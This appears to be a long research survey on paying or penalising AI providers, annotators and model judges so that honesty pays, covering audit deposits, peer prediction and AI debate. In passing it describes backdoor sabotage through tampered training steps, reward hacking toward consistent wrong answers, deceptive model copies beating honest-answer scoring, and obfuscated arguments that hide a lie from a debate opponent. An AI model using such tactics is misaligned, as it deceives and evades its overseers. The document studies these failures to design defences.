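Small differences build up over a training run, so tolerances are harder to set. In Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, the provider saves the model's state at regular intervals. After training, a committee replays a random sample of the intervals and compares gradients, the quantities that determine each update to the weights. If any sampled interval fails, the provider loses both its fee R and an amount L from its deposit. Let V be whatever else the provider gains if its tampering succeeds, such as the use of a hidden backdoor. Honest training pays better when

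**(q − a)(R + L) > g + (1 − q)V**

This is the basic condition, with the fee as the bonus, the forfeit as the penalty, and an added term for sabotage. Su and colleagues calculated the deposits for a million-step run that saves its state every 2,000 steps.

| Share of intervals audited | Extra computing | Committee's cost | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | $1.24 | $2,436 |
| 5% | 14.3% | $6.20 | $493 |
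| 10% | 28.4% | $12.40 | $256 |
| 15% | 42.4% | $18.60 | $181 |

The deposits come to about $24 divided by the audit rate, plus the committee's cost, so they don't account for false alarms, which matter most to the honest provider. In tests on honest training, the strictest version of the limits wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of steps. Tripling the limits removed nearly all false rejections, but limits set on a collection of mathematics problems still rejected 1.1% of honest intervals when the training data changed to general instructions. A 5% audit of this run opens 25 intervals, and the provider loses the deposit if any of them fails. At 1.1% per interval, an honest provider would fail about one audit in four and lose an average of about $120 per job, five times what it could save by cheating. To keep the failure rate for the whole job at the 0.5% that Su and colleagues assume, at most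 about one honest interval in 5,000 can fail.

The deposits in the table are also calculated for a provider that cheats to save money. Sabotage can be worth far more than those savings and require tampering with only a few steps. In one experiment, tampering with 100 of 10,000 training steps was enough to make a model give a chosen wrong answer, while an image model's overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. A provider that tampers with one interval has only a 5% chance of being caught under a 5% audit. If the sabotage is worth $10,000 to the provider, the fee and deposit must together exceed about $190,000 to deter it.

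How much fraud the committee misses depends on what it compares. An earlier method checked the weights, and Cao, Doger and Ulukus (2025) recount in *SEDULity* how later researchers forged that method's proofs with much less computation than honest training requires. When Su and colleagues compared weights at 2,000-step intervals, every targeted attack on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model passed the check, whereas comparing gradients stopped all of them.

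### One deposit and thousands of queries

A provider that answers thousands of queries can save money by cheating on every one, but it can never lose more than its deposit. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) proved in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* that the usual calculation can therefore fail when each detected fraud costs the provider only part of its deposit.

Suppose the provider saves 1 per round by cheating, faces an audit in one round out of ten, and forfeits 20% of its remaining deposit each time an audit catches it. With a deposit of 50, the expected forfeit is 0.1 × 0.2 × 50 = 1, which equals the saving. After one catch the deposit is 40 and the expected forfeit falls to 0.8, and after two it falls to 0.64. Cheating therefore becomes more profitable each time the provider is caught.

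Let c be the audit rate, α the share forfeited, D the initial deposit and δ the provider's patience, meaning the weight it gives each round relative to the one before. Here patience mostly reflects the chance that the provider will still be in business. Honesty can be the best policy only if

**cαD ≥ g[1 + δcα/(1 − δ)]**

The bracketed term is the extra deposit that repetition requires. In the example, D must be 69 at a patience of 0.95, 149 at 0.99 and about 1,050 at 0.999. It rises with patience because a more patient provider has more time to profit from a deposit that has already shrunk.

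Taking a provider's whole deposit the first time it is caught makes cheating less profitable than honesty, because the provider also loses its future business. In simulations, this rule left cheats more than 80% worse off than honest providers. But it would also ruin an honest provider after one false alarm, so many systems take only part of the deposit. Expelling providers whose deposit falls below a minimum adds little deterrence to partial penalties, because a provider must be caught many times before it is expelled.

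Shang and colleagues conclude that three existing designs, including EigenAI and *VeriLLM*, pass the one-round test but leave cheating profitable in the long run, by 1.5% to 8.2% of honest earnings. Their own figures give reason to doubt this. They estimate that deposits in such systems are 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward per round, but calculate that a system like EigenAI needs a deposit of only about 130 times the reward at a patience of 0.95, and 175 times at 0.995. The theorem still matters for systems with smaller deposits, or where one deposit backs several services.

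#### Making the past count

Shang and colleagues propose a remedy with three parts. First, the system audits a provider more often when its behaviour looks suspicious, for example when its response times change or its answers differ from other providers'. Second, the share of the deposit that a provider forfeits rises as its record worsens, from 20% for a trusted provider to 50% for a known cheat in their suggested settings. Third, a provider that wants to leave gets its deposit back gradually over 200 rounds, and can still forfeit the part not yet returned.

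Let h be the audit rate multiplied by the share forfeited, both at the levels that a persistent cheat eventually faces, and let τ be the number of rounds over which the deposit comes back. Their condition for deterrence is

**g ≤ hD[1 + hδ(1 − δ^τ)/(1 − δ)]**

If g = 1, h = 0.1 and D = 5, the immediate expected forfeit is half the saving, but by this formula any provider with a patience of at least 0.91 stays honest, which means any provider that expects to stay for about 11 rounds or more. With a fixed audit rate and a fixed share whose product is also 0.1, the deposit would have to be 20. Patience now helps the designer, because a provider that expects to stay has more to lose from a bad record.

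This second theorem covers only providers that cheat at a constant rate, and it relies on assumptions about how suspicion grows with cheating. The simulations do not fully support it. For one group of settings the formula gave a threshold of 0.932, yet simulated providers with a patience of 0.95 still gained 6.2% by cheating steadily and 9.3% by cheating and then leaving. Larger forfeits for first offences solved the problem in further simulations:

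| Rule | Share forfeited at first | Gain from steady cheating | Gain from cheating, then leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed audits and forfeits | 50% | 9.4% | 11.8% |
| Three-part remedy | 10% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Three-part remedy | 20% | 2.9% | −1.2% |
| Three-part remedy | 30% | 0% | −8.8% |
| Three-part remedy | 50% | 0% | −31.4% |

The remedy helps, but a designer should set the first forfeit by simulation rather than by the formula for patience. Shang and colleagues did not observe real providers under these rules.

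### The price of corrupting the judges

All these calculations assume that the judges report honestly. Yao and colleagues assume an honest majority on the committee, as do Su and colleagues, while Alves and colleagues assume that honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of the money at stake. Whether these assumptions are realistic depends on the cost of corrupting the judges relative to what the provider stands to forfeit.

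In the example with five judges, a provider facing a forfeit of 100 needs three votes, so it can offer up to 33 for each. An honest verdict earns a judge 1 after costs. By Becker and Stigler's condition for resisting bribes, if one bribe in ten is detected, each judge must have about 300 at stake, three times what the provider forfeits. In Shi and Joo's scheme, judges also put down deposits, and anyone can challenge their ruling before a new judge. The deposits supply the required stake, provided that someone further along the chain of challenges is honest and willing to check.

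Drawing the judges at random, after the provider has fixed its answer, makes bribery less reliable. If 30% of the available judges are corrupt, a committee of five has a corrupt majority about 16% of the time. Bribery is much less likely to succeed if one honest member can overturn the others. In *VeriLLM*, any single verifier can submit a cryptographic proof that a disputed part of the computation is wrong, and a program accepts the proof however the others voted. All five members would then have to be corrupt, which happens about 0.24% of the time. The proof takes a lot of computation but is needed only in a dispute.

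#### Paying a conspirator to defect

A customer can also make providers who conspire distrust each other. In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017), the customer gives the same job to two providers and compares the results. The providers could agree to return the same wrong answer, and each could put up money that it loses to the other if it breaks the agreement. To counter this, the customer makes a secret offer to whichever provider reports the plot.

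The informer gives the customer the correct answer in private but still submits the agreed wrong answer in public, so its partner has no grounds to claim the money. To fund the reward, the customer locks up w + 2d − h, where w is the fee, d is each provider's deposit and h is now the cost of settling a dispute. With a fee of 12, deposits of 100 and a dispute cost of 15, the customer locks up 197, which is enough to refund the informer's forfeited deposit and add most of its partner's. Since each provider saves only 6 by cheating, informing is far more profitable than keeping the agreement.

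*Breaking the Secret* (2026) extends the idea to groups of robots and other physical agents. An informer has to put down a deposit, which discourages false reports. The informer then appears to suffer the same penalty as everyone else, but later receives a private refund. If the remaining conspirators all abandon the plot at once to make the report look false, the informer collects the money they had pledged to one another.

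*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests using AI agents as informers and paying them a bounty for each confirmed report of collusion. Some would take part in the market, and others would only watch it. The agents could deter collusion without being certain of it, since even an unreliable signal raises the risk of exposure. But a bounty also rewards lucky accusations, so the agents, like challengers, would need to put down deposits.

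If a conspiracy controls the committee anyway, EigenAI's remaining depositors can, as a last resort, abandon the corrupted record and continue from a version in which the conspirators lose their money. Alves and colleagues argue that this threat keeps long-term participants honest. They do not estimate how much effort it would take to organise, and depositors are unlikely to make that effort over one customer's wrong answer.

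## Payment for agreement when the truth cannot be checked

A committee judging a dispute over computing can repeat the computation, but human preference labels cannot be checked this way. Developers collect these labels by showing annotators two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, then train a language model towards the preferred answers. The latest models rely on millions of these labels, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that tired or inexpert annotators often produce poor ones without any bad intent. Because nobody can mark "the first answer is better" as right or wrong, the designer can only compare it with other annotators' reports. Economists call payment based on such comparisons peer prediction.

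### Why simple agreement fails

The simplest scheme pays two annotators whenever they agree. They can then agree every time by always choosing the first answer, without reading either.

Annotators paid for agreement can profit from laziness without coordinating. Suppose they rate single answers as acceptable or harmful, nine answers in ten are acceptable, and a careful annotator recognises either kind 80% of the time. Two careful annotators agree on 68% of answers. An annotator who always writes "acceptable" agrees with a careful colleague on 74%, and so earns more even when everyone else is honest.

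Honest people with unusual opinions also earn less when payment depends on agreement. A careful annotator who finds an answer harmful should expect a colleague to agree only 38% of the time, and would earn more by not reporting the harm.

Rewarding agreement during training causes similar trouble. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers each question several times and earns a reward for every answer that matches its most common one. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) trained a small Qwen model this way on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that its most common answer was wrong on half of them. Among problems where the model had not settled on an answer at the start, 66% to 79% ended with at least 95% of its answers identical. Accuracy on a single try rose from 35% to 48% because the model settled on its most common answer, which was often right,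 but when that answer was wrong, the model could stop producing the right one.

A bonus for rare answers prevented this collapse. After training with the bonus, the model solved only 37% of problems on a single try, but it solved 71% at least once in 32 tries, compared with 56% without the bonus. Hwang and Hwang also proved, in a simplified model, that a bonus that treats all answers alike cannot correct a wrong majority. In another of their experiments, with multiple-choice questions, the model mostly settled on the same letter for every question, much like annotators who always choose the first answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that learned to put a wrong but consistent answer in the box for its final result.

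### A bonus for one match and a penalty for another

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway. An annotator earns 1 for matching a colleague on the same item and loses 1 if their report on a second item matches the colleague's report on a third. Because the second and third items are unrelated, a match between those reports reflects only how often each person gives each answer.

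| Behaviour | Match on the same item | Match on different items | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a careful colleague | 0.68 | 0.615 | 0.065 |
| Always "acceptable", with a careful colleague | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Both always "acceptable" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Careful work now pays the most, but only by 0.065 per item. If an annotator would read an answer properly only for an extra 3, the designer must multiply all the payments by about 46. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest work by everyone is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays the annotators more.

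This scheme needs items that look alike in advance, and preference comparisons don't fit that description. If most people prefer answer A to B and B to C, they probably also prefer A to C, so the comparisons are connected. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turned this connection into a payment. For annotator i, the designer picks two other annotators, j and k, and pays

**2(1[i agrees with j] − 1[i agrees with k])**

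where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The payment is therefore 2, 0 or −2.

It rewards honesty if j is more likely than k to share i's opinion, whichever opinion i holds. Chen, Feng and Yu call this condition uniform dominance. Writing S for each annotator's honest opinion, with 1 for "first answer better" and −1 for "second answer better", it requires both

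Pr(Sj = 1 given Si = 1) > Pr(Sk = 1 given Si = 1)

Pr(Sj = −1 given Si = −1) > Pr(Sk = −1 given Si = −1)

The advantage must hold whichever answer an annotator preferred, not just on average. If j were the more likely match only for annotators who preferred the first answer, those who preferred the second would gain by misreporting.

Suppose that i's honest opinion matches j's with probability 0.7 and k's with probability 0.4, and that j and k are honest except in the last row.

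| What annotator i does | Agrees with j | Agrees with k | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Reports the opposite | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Gives the same blind answer as everyone else | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Chen, Feng and Yu also proved that this is essentially the only payment that works. Any payment rule that makes honesty strictly best in every case of uniform dominance must be a positive multiple of this one, plus an amount that i's own report cannot affect.

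#### Finding the two colleagues

When annotator i compares A with B, the designer adds a third answer, C, and has annotator j compare C with B and annotator k compare C with A. If i prefers A to B, that is some evidence that A is good and B is poor. C is then more likely to beat B, so j is more likely to report "first", as i did. C is also less likely to beat A, so k is more likely to report "second". If i prefers B, the same reasoning applies in reverse.

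If all rankings of the three answers are equally likely and nobody makes mistakes, i agrees with j two thirds of the time and with k one third of the time, so an honest annotator earns 0.67 on average. If each annotator picks the worse answer 10% of the time, the probabilities become 0.61 and 0.39, and the average payoff for honesty falls to 0.43.

The penalty of −2 applies exactly when the three reports form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The bonus of 2 applies when reversing i's report would form one.

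### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if people are more likely than not to prefer A to B, and B to C, they prefer A to C with a higher probability than either. Several standard models of ranking satisfy this assumption. The chance of each opinion must also not depend on which annotator gives it, and annotators must have no reason to favour an answer before seeing it. Every comparison must have the two linked comparisons it needs, which a designer can arrange for any set of comparisons by collecting at most six times as many.

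Under these conditions, with at least three answers and three annotators, honest reporting is a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who alone reports differently earns less. No other *symmetric* equilibrium, where all annotators follow the same rule, pays each annotator more on average. The only one that pays as much is the one where everyone swaps the labels, reporting "first" when they mean "second".

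No payment based on agreement alone can rule out this relabelling, because reports that agree still agree when every report is reversed. The designer would need some outside knowledge of the answers, though one pair with an obvious winner might be enough. The theorem also does not settle whether some asymmetric equilibrium pays more than honesty. Chen, Feng and Yu consider such an equilibrium unlikely to arise because it would require complicated coordination.

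They tested the payment on existing data, starting with rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people they had selected to fit the transitivity assumption. For each person, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other people at random 100 times and averaged the payments. More than 75% of people had a positive average payment with their real rankings, compared with about half when everyone's answers were replaced with random ones. A person also did worse with random answers than with the real ranking when everyone else's rankings were real.

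In the second test, the question was whether each of 1,892 members of the music site Last.fm listened to Lady Gaga. About a third did. Because friends tend to have similar tastes, j was a friend of the member and k was not. Honest answers earned 0.37 on average and random ones almost nothing. Both results support the assumption that suitable reference reports exist in real data. But nobody in either dataset was answering to earn this payment, and random answers are easy to beat.

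The assumption that people are alike can also fail. Chen, Feng and Yu give the example of phone buyers, some of whom want the newest technology while others want stability and a low price. A buyer who wants the newest technology may gain by misreporting if both reference reports come from cautious buyers. Political questions could cause the same problem.

### Why the penalties should be real

A designer who cannot collect penalties could add 2 to every payment in Chen, Feng and Yu's scheme. This would not change the incentives, but if every annotator answered blindly, each would earn 2 per comparison instead of nothing.

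In *Dwelling on the Negative*, Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues (2013) studied a simpler scheme that pays annotators for agreement and may charge them for disagreement. Annotators in their model differ in ability, and effort is costly. Ruling out negative payments raised the designer's expected cost by a factor of 2 to 5.

Suppose effort costs 1, the better answer is equally likely to be first or second, and the colleague is right 90% of the time. The designer wants annotators to take part if they are right at least 75% of the time. An annotator who is right exactly 75% of the time agrees with the colleague on 70% of comparisons, while one who guesses agrees on 50%.

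| | Pay 2.5 for agreement, charge 2.5 for disagreement | Pay 5 for agreement, charge nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Guesser's average pay | 0 | 2.5 |
| Average pay at 75% accuracy, before effort | 1 | 3.5 |
| Average pay at 90% accuracy, before effort | 1.6 | 4.1 |

Under both schemes, effort starts to be worthwhile at 75% accuracy. With the penalty, a less able annotator would lose money by trying and earn nothing by guessing, so has no reason to sign up. Without the penalty, the same annotator could sign up and earn money by guessing. Witkowski and colleagues showed that well-chosen negative payments can set the cut-off at any level of ability, and that this self-selection costs no more than if the designer could test each person's ability directly.

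### Agreement on something other than quality

Under a bonus-penalty payment, blind answers earn nothing only if they ignore the items. Annotators who all chose the longer answer would still produce a consistent ranking. In the example with three answers, they would agree with j two thirds of the time and with k one third of the time, earning 0.67 each, while honest annotators who make mistakes 10% of the time earn only 0.43. The theorem does not rule out this higher payment, because it assumes that reports depend only on each annotator's opinion of the pair.

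Copying a language model works the same way and may be more tempting. Two annotators who ask the same model will often agree, and their answers will vary from item to item, even if neither reads anything. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that up to 40% of workers on one platform used language models to cheat at summarising text.

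To avoid paying annotators for copying a language model, the designer can ask a model to label the questions too. The designer then pays an annotator for matching a colleague's report on the same question, and penalises them for matching the colleague's report on a different question to which the model gave the same label. An annotator who only repeats the model's label is equally likely to match either report, so they earn about zero. To earn more, they need information beyond the model's label.

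Zhang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, replacing some of the human annotators with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common label. The researchers measured how often a genuine annotator outscored a cheat, where 0.5 is chance.

| Scoring method | Average | Lowest tenth of crowds at or below |
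|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Bonus and penalty | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Bonus and penalty, adjusted for the model's labels | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The adjustment worked reliably when the designer used the same model as the cheating annotators. With a different model, copied answers often stayed clearly correlated with human opinions. Answers from two runs of the same model also remained somewhat correlated after the adjustment, so an annotator who blended an honest opinion with the model's answer might still profit. Zhang and colleagues think few real annotators would go to that trouble, and their guarantee covers only simpler kinds of cheating.

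### Scoring language models against each other

Researchers have begun to apply peer prediction to language models when no overseer can judge the answers. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, showed GPT-4o-mini two responses and asked whether they came from the same source, such as the same news article. They scored a pair of agents by

(share of matching pairs called "same source") − (share of shuffled pairs called "same source")

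which is a bonus for real overlap and a penalty for text so generic that it seems to match anything.

They tried this on translation, summarising and peer review, with about 30 agents per task. Some agents worked faithfully, while others distorted the content or made little effort. In nine of the ten datasets, the score ranked a pair of faithful agents above a pair that included a bad one 70% to 77% of the time. For reviews of scientific papers the figure was 54%, close to chance. When the same model was asked which response was better, it did worse than the score in nine of the ten datasets, even when it was given the source.

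When Robertson and Koyejo added odd capitals, padding or tags to summaries of Reddit posts, their method still scored between 71% and 76%, while the quality judge's score dropped to between 54% and 67%. They did not test an agent that includes as many source details as possible, useful or not. Such an agent could raise its score while its summaries got worse.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used a small model, the "expert", to measure how much one model's answer helps to predict another's. The first model's score is

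log Pr(second answer, given the first) − log Pr(second answer)

If the first answer raises the probability the expert assigns to the second from 0.2 to 0.5, its reward is log 2.5, or about 0.92. If the models and the expert have the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium with at least as high a reward as any other, as in the theorem for annotators.

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs and no answer key. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training with rewards from a 7-billion-parameter judge model recovered less.

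A weak expert is an advantage because it cannot work out the answer alone and has to rely on what it reads. The score's correlation with correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. An ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A designer would need some questions with known answers to find out whether the method works in a new field.

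In Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, three models with about 7 billion parameters judged whether answers were correct and adjusted their verdicts to earn more from matching each other. For each pair of judges, the payment multiplies together two versions of the following quantity, from separate batches of questions:

(both say "correct") × (both say "incorrect") − (only the first says "correct") × (only the second says "correct")

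A judge that always says "correct" makes this zero. The judges' majority vote scored 87.0% on a set of school science questions and 70.7% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 78.0% and 60.0% for the best alternative. On GPQA, which consists of very hard science questions, it rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

#### Shared mistakes

Chen, Zhu and colleagues assume that the judges' errors are independent given the true answer, on the grounds that the models run separately. But models that run separately can have learned the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this is more common when both models are more accurate overall. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that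 both got wrong, although the two have no publicly known connection.

Newer models also make the same mistakes as one another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models shared confident mistakes, but this finding rests on only 46 questions.

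A bonus-penalty payment can make such errors worse. Suppose a model can work out the right answer to a yes-or-no question, but can also predict that j will repeat a popular mistake with probability 0.8, while k is equally likely to give either answer. The expected payment is 2(0.2 − 0.5) = −0.6 for the right answer and 2(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6 for the mistake. The payment rewards predicting what others will report, so it favours the truth only if the others tend to report it.

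Groups that deceive together gain in the same way. Qiu and colleagues tested four copies of a model, some with instructions to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored below the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored above them. With a much smaller expert, honest answers usually still scored higher when two of the four copies were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

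### A promise that costs nothing

An outsider can also get an honest group to give a false answer without any prior agreement among its members. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes the method, which Andrew Miller devised. Suppose jurors vote on whether a provider cheated, and each juror who votes with the majority earns P = 10. The provider was honest, so the correct vote is "no". An attacker credibly promises that if the majority votes "no", he will pay everyone who voted "yes" 11, which is P plus a small amount epsilon.

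| One juror's vote | Most others vote "no" | Most others vote "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | 10 | 0 |
| "Yes", without the promise | 0 | 10 |
| "Yes", with the promise | 11 | 10 |

Voting "yes" is now the dominant strategy. If all the jurors do so, "yes" wins and the attacker, unlike someone offering an ordinary bribe, owes nothing.

An attacker can make a similar promise to annotators under bonus-penalty payments. In the example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, an annotator who alone reverses an honest opinion earns 1.2 less on average, so a promise of slightly more than 1.2 covers the loss. If everyone else reverses, an annotator earns 0.6 by reversing and loses 0.6 by being honest, and the attacker again need not pay. The attacker would have to know who had reversed an opinion, which is easiest when the honest answer is obvious.

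Buterin considered several defences. If jurors in the minority also forfeit a deposit of 100, the attacker must promise more than 110. The attacker still pays nothing if the attack succeeds, but must convince the jurors that the money is available. In another defence, each round of jurors decides whom to reward in the previous round. But an attacker who actually pays to corrupt one round gives jurors in all the earlier rounds a reason to vote falsely too. Jurors could also arrange for 51% to vote truthfully and 49% to vote falsely, so that the truth wins and the attacker has to pay the 49%. But each truthful juror would then gain by switching to a false vote.

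In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), Buterin concluded that anyone who can commit to a large enough bribe can still exploit such schemes. He added that Bitcoin mining has the same weakness in theory but had survived, perhaps because enough miners would refuse to take part.

Some annotators would misreport their preferences even without a bribe. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers people who do so to steer the finished model, and changes how training combines the labels instead of paying the annotators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists ideology among the possible causes of distorted labels. Chen, Feng and Yu's theorem does not account for such motives, and a payment of a few cents is unlikely to outweigh them.

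### Adding a few known answers

A small amount of reliable information can remove many of the bad equilibria. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that if each item has any nonzero chance of including a trusted rater who is honest and right more than half the time, then careful honesty by everyone is essentially the only equilibrium. The designer does not need to know who the trusted rater is. If all the others answer blindly, a careful rater still earns something when their report is compared with the trusted rater's.

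The payments may have to be very large, though. In the earlier example, careful work earned 0.065 more than blind answers when the colleague was also careful. If only one colleague in twenty is careful, the advantage shrinks to about 0.003, and the payments must be multiplied by roughly 930 instead of 46 to cover an effort cost of 3. Dasgupta and Ghosh also argued that relying only on checks against known answers would waste too much effort.

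Checks also stop an attacker from corrupting the jury for free. Suppose the designer finds out the truth in one case out of twenty and fines each juror who voted falsely. A false "yes" vote with a corrupt majority then earns an average of 10 minus a twentieth of the fine, so any fine above 200 makes the true vote better. With a fine of 300, a false vote loses 5 on average even when the attack succeeds, so the attacker has to actually pay each juror at least 5.

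For preference labels, the designer can mix in pairs with a clear winner. Even a few would expose annotators who had swapped the labels or always chose the first answer. Some pairs need a shorter answer that is plainly better, to catch annotators who judge by length. Catching annotators who copy a language model requires pairs that popular models get wrong, as with the sentinel tasks that Yin and colleagues proposed.

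## Rewards that set AI systems with different goals against each other

Rewarding agents for agreement fails when they share a mistake or have a common reason to lie. A designer can instead give two agents opposite interests, so each gains by exposing the other's errors.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI agents by having them debate each other. Two agents answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each agent's reward is its chance of winning, so one agent's bonus is the other's penalty, and no deal between them can raise both rewards.

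"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two agents are asked where a traveller should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether the passport can arrive in time, rather than compare everything about the two places.

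Suppose the winner earns S, and an honest agent beats a lying one with probability w. If both are honest or both lie, each wins half the time.

| | Second agent is honest | Second agent lies |
|---|---|---|
| First agent is honest | S/2, S/2 | wS, (1 − w)S |
| First agent lies | (1 − w)S, wS | S/2, S/2 |

Whatever the other agent does, switching from lying to honesty raises an agent's chance of winning by w − ½. If lying also brings it a private gain of g, honesty is at least as good when

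**S(w − ½) ≥ g**

This has the same form as the basic condition, with w − ½ in place of q − a. If w is below one half, a larger prize only makes lying more attractive. The case for debate therefore depends on the value of w, and it rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this claim as something to test in each setting. Where it holds, they hope that both agents will be truthful in every equilibrium and that training will find an equilibrium.

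Complexity theory gives some reason for optimism. Suppose an agent claims that there are a certain number of primes below 2⁴⁰ (roughly a trillion). It must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, the agent splits it again, and after 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can easily test. In general, a judge limited to fairly quick computations can settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE, provided both debaters play perfectly.

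Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw only those pixels. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could not fake a pixel, though, which made lying harder than it is in a verbal debate.

### Lies that nobody can locate

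The opponent in the prime-counting debate has to know which half is false. A dishonest agent can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which splits a false claim into parts so that nobody can find the faulty one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number that is the product of two huge primes. The dishonest agent claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. A quick test proves that the number is not prime, so both agents know that one range must contain a factor. Finding that range would require factoring the number, which is infeasible, so the honest agent has to guess and usually loses. Such arguments have also emerged in experiments.

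One solution is to make the agent write out its whole argument in a form a human could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that the side arguing for the correct answer then has the higher expected payoff, even with limited computing power. For a large software change, however, the agent would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

#### Betting on probabilities

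Prover-estimator debate keeps the arguments short. It goes through these steps:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator states the probability that it is true.
2. The prover can bet that this probability is too low or too high. It then splits its claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator states how likely each combination of subclaims is to be true, and a random draw from these new probabilities decides the bet. The prover therefore has to predict the direction of the error before it sees them.
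4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with the estimator's probability for that subclaim. In the last round, human judgement decides the bet instead of a random draw.

If the earlier probability was p and the outcome is z (1 for true, 0 for false), a bet on "too low" pays the prover

stake × (z − p)

and a bet on "too high" pays the opposite. The estimator loses whatever the prover wins. The prover also gets a small initial reward if a draw from the estimator's first probability matches its answer.

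In the example with the huge number, the estimator can assign each range a 90% chance of being empty, with exactly one range containing a factor. This is consistent with its original answer that the number is not prime. A prover that picks a range and bets that 90% is too low wins 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so it averages zero. The estimator only needs to know how likely a mistake is and doesn't have to locate it.

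An honest prover has a harder time, because a dishonest estimator can state the same probabilities when the number is prime. Each is wrong by only 0.1, but together they make a true claim look certainly false. The designer compensates by multiplying the stake in each round by ρ, which measures how strongly the conclusion depends on its parts. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4, because at least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed for the claim to be false.

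Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the depth of the argument. This requires that the prover can answer every subclaim and that its argument's ρ is no larger than the designer assumed. If either condition fails, an honest prover may lose, but an estimator can still keep a dishonest prover's payoff low, so the method errs towards rejecting true claims.

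The costs are considerable. With an argument five levels deep, training needs on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal when ρ is 4, and 100,000 when ρ is 10. The bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of 8 to the power of q, where q is the number of subclaims per step:

- 64 for two subclaims
- about a billion for ten subclaims

A practical version would have to split claims into very few parts. An early version of the theorem defined stability wrongly, and the corrected proof dates from July 2026. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments to others.

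### What happens with real judges

Honesty had a small advantage over lying when people judged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges began with a mistaken belief. Reading a debate raised the share who chose the right answer from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single advocate did not help; the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

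If w is 0.576, the prize for winning has to be about 13 times the private gain from lying. Groups of judges whose votes carried different weights did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance.

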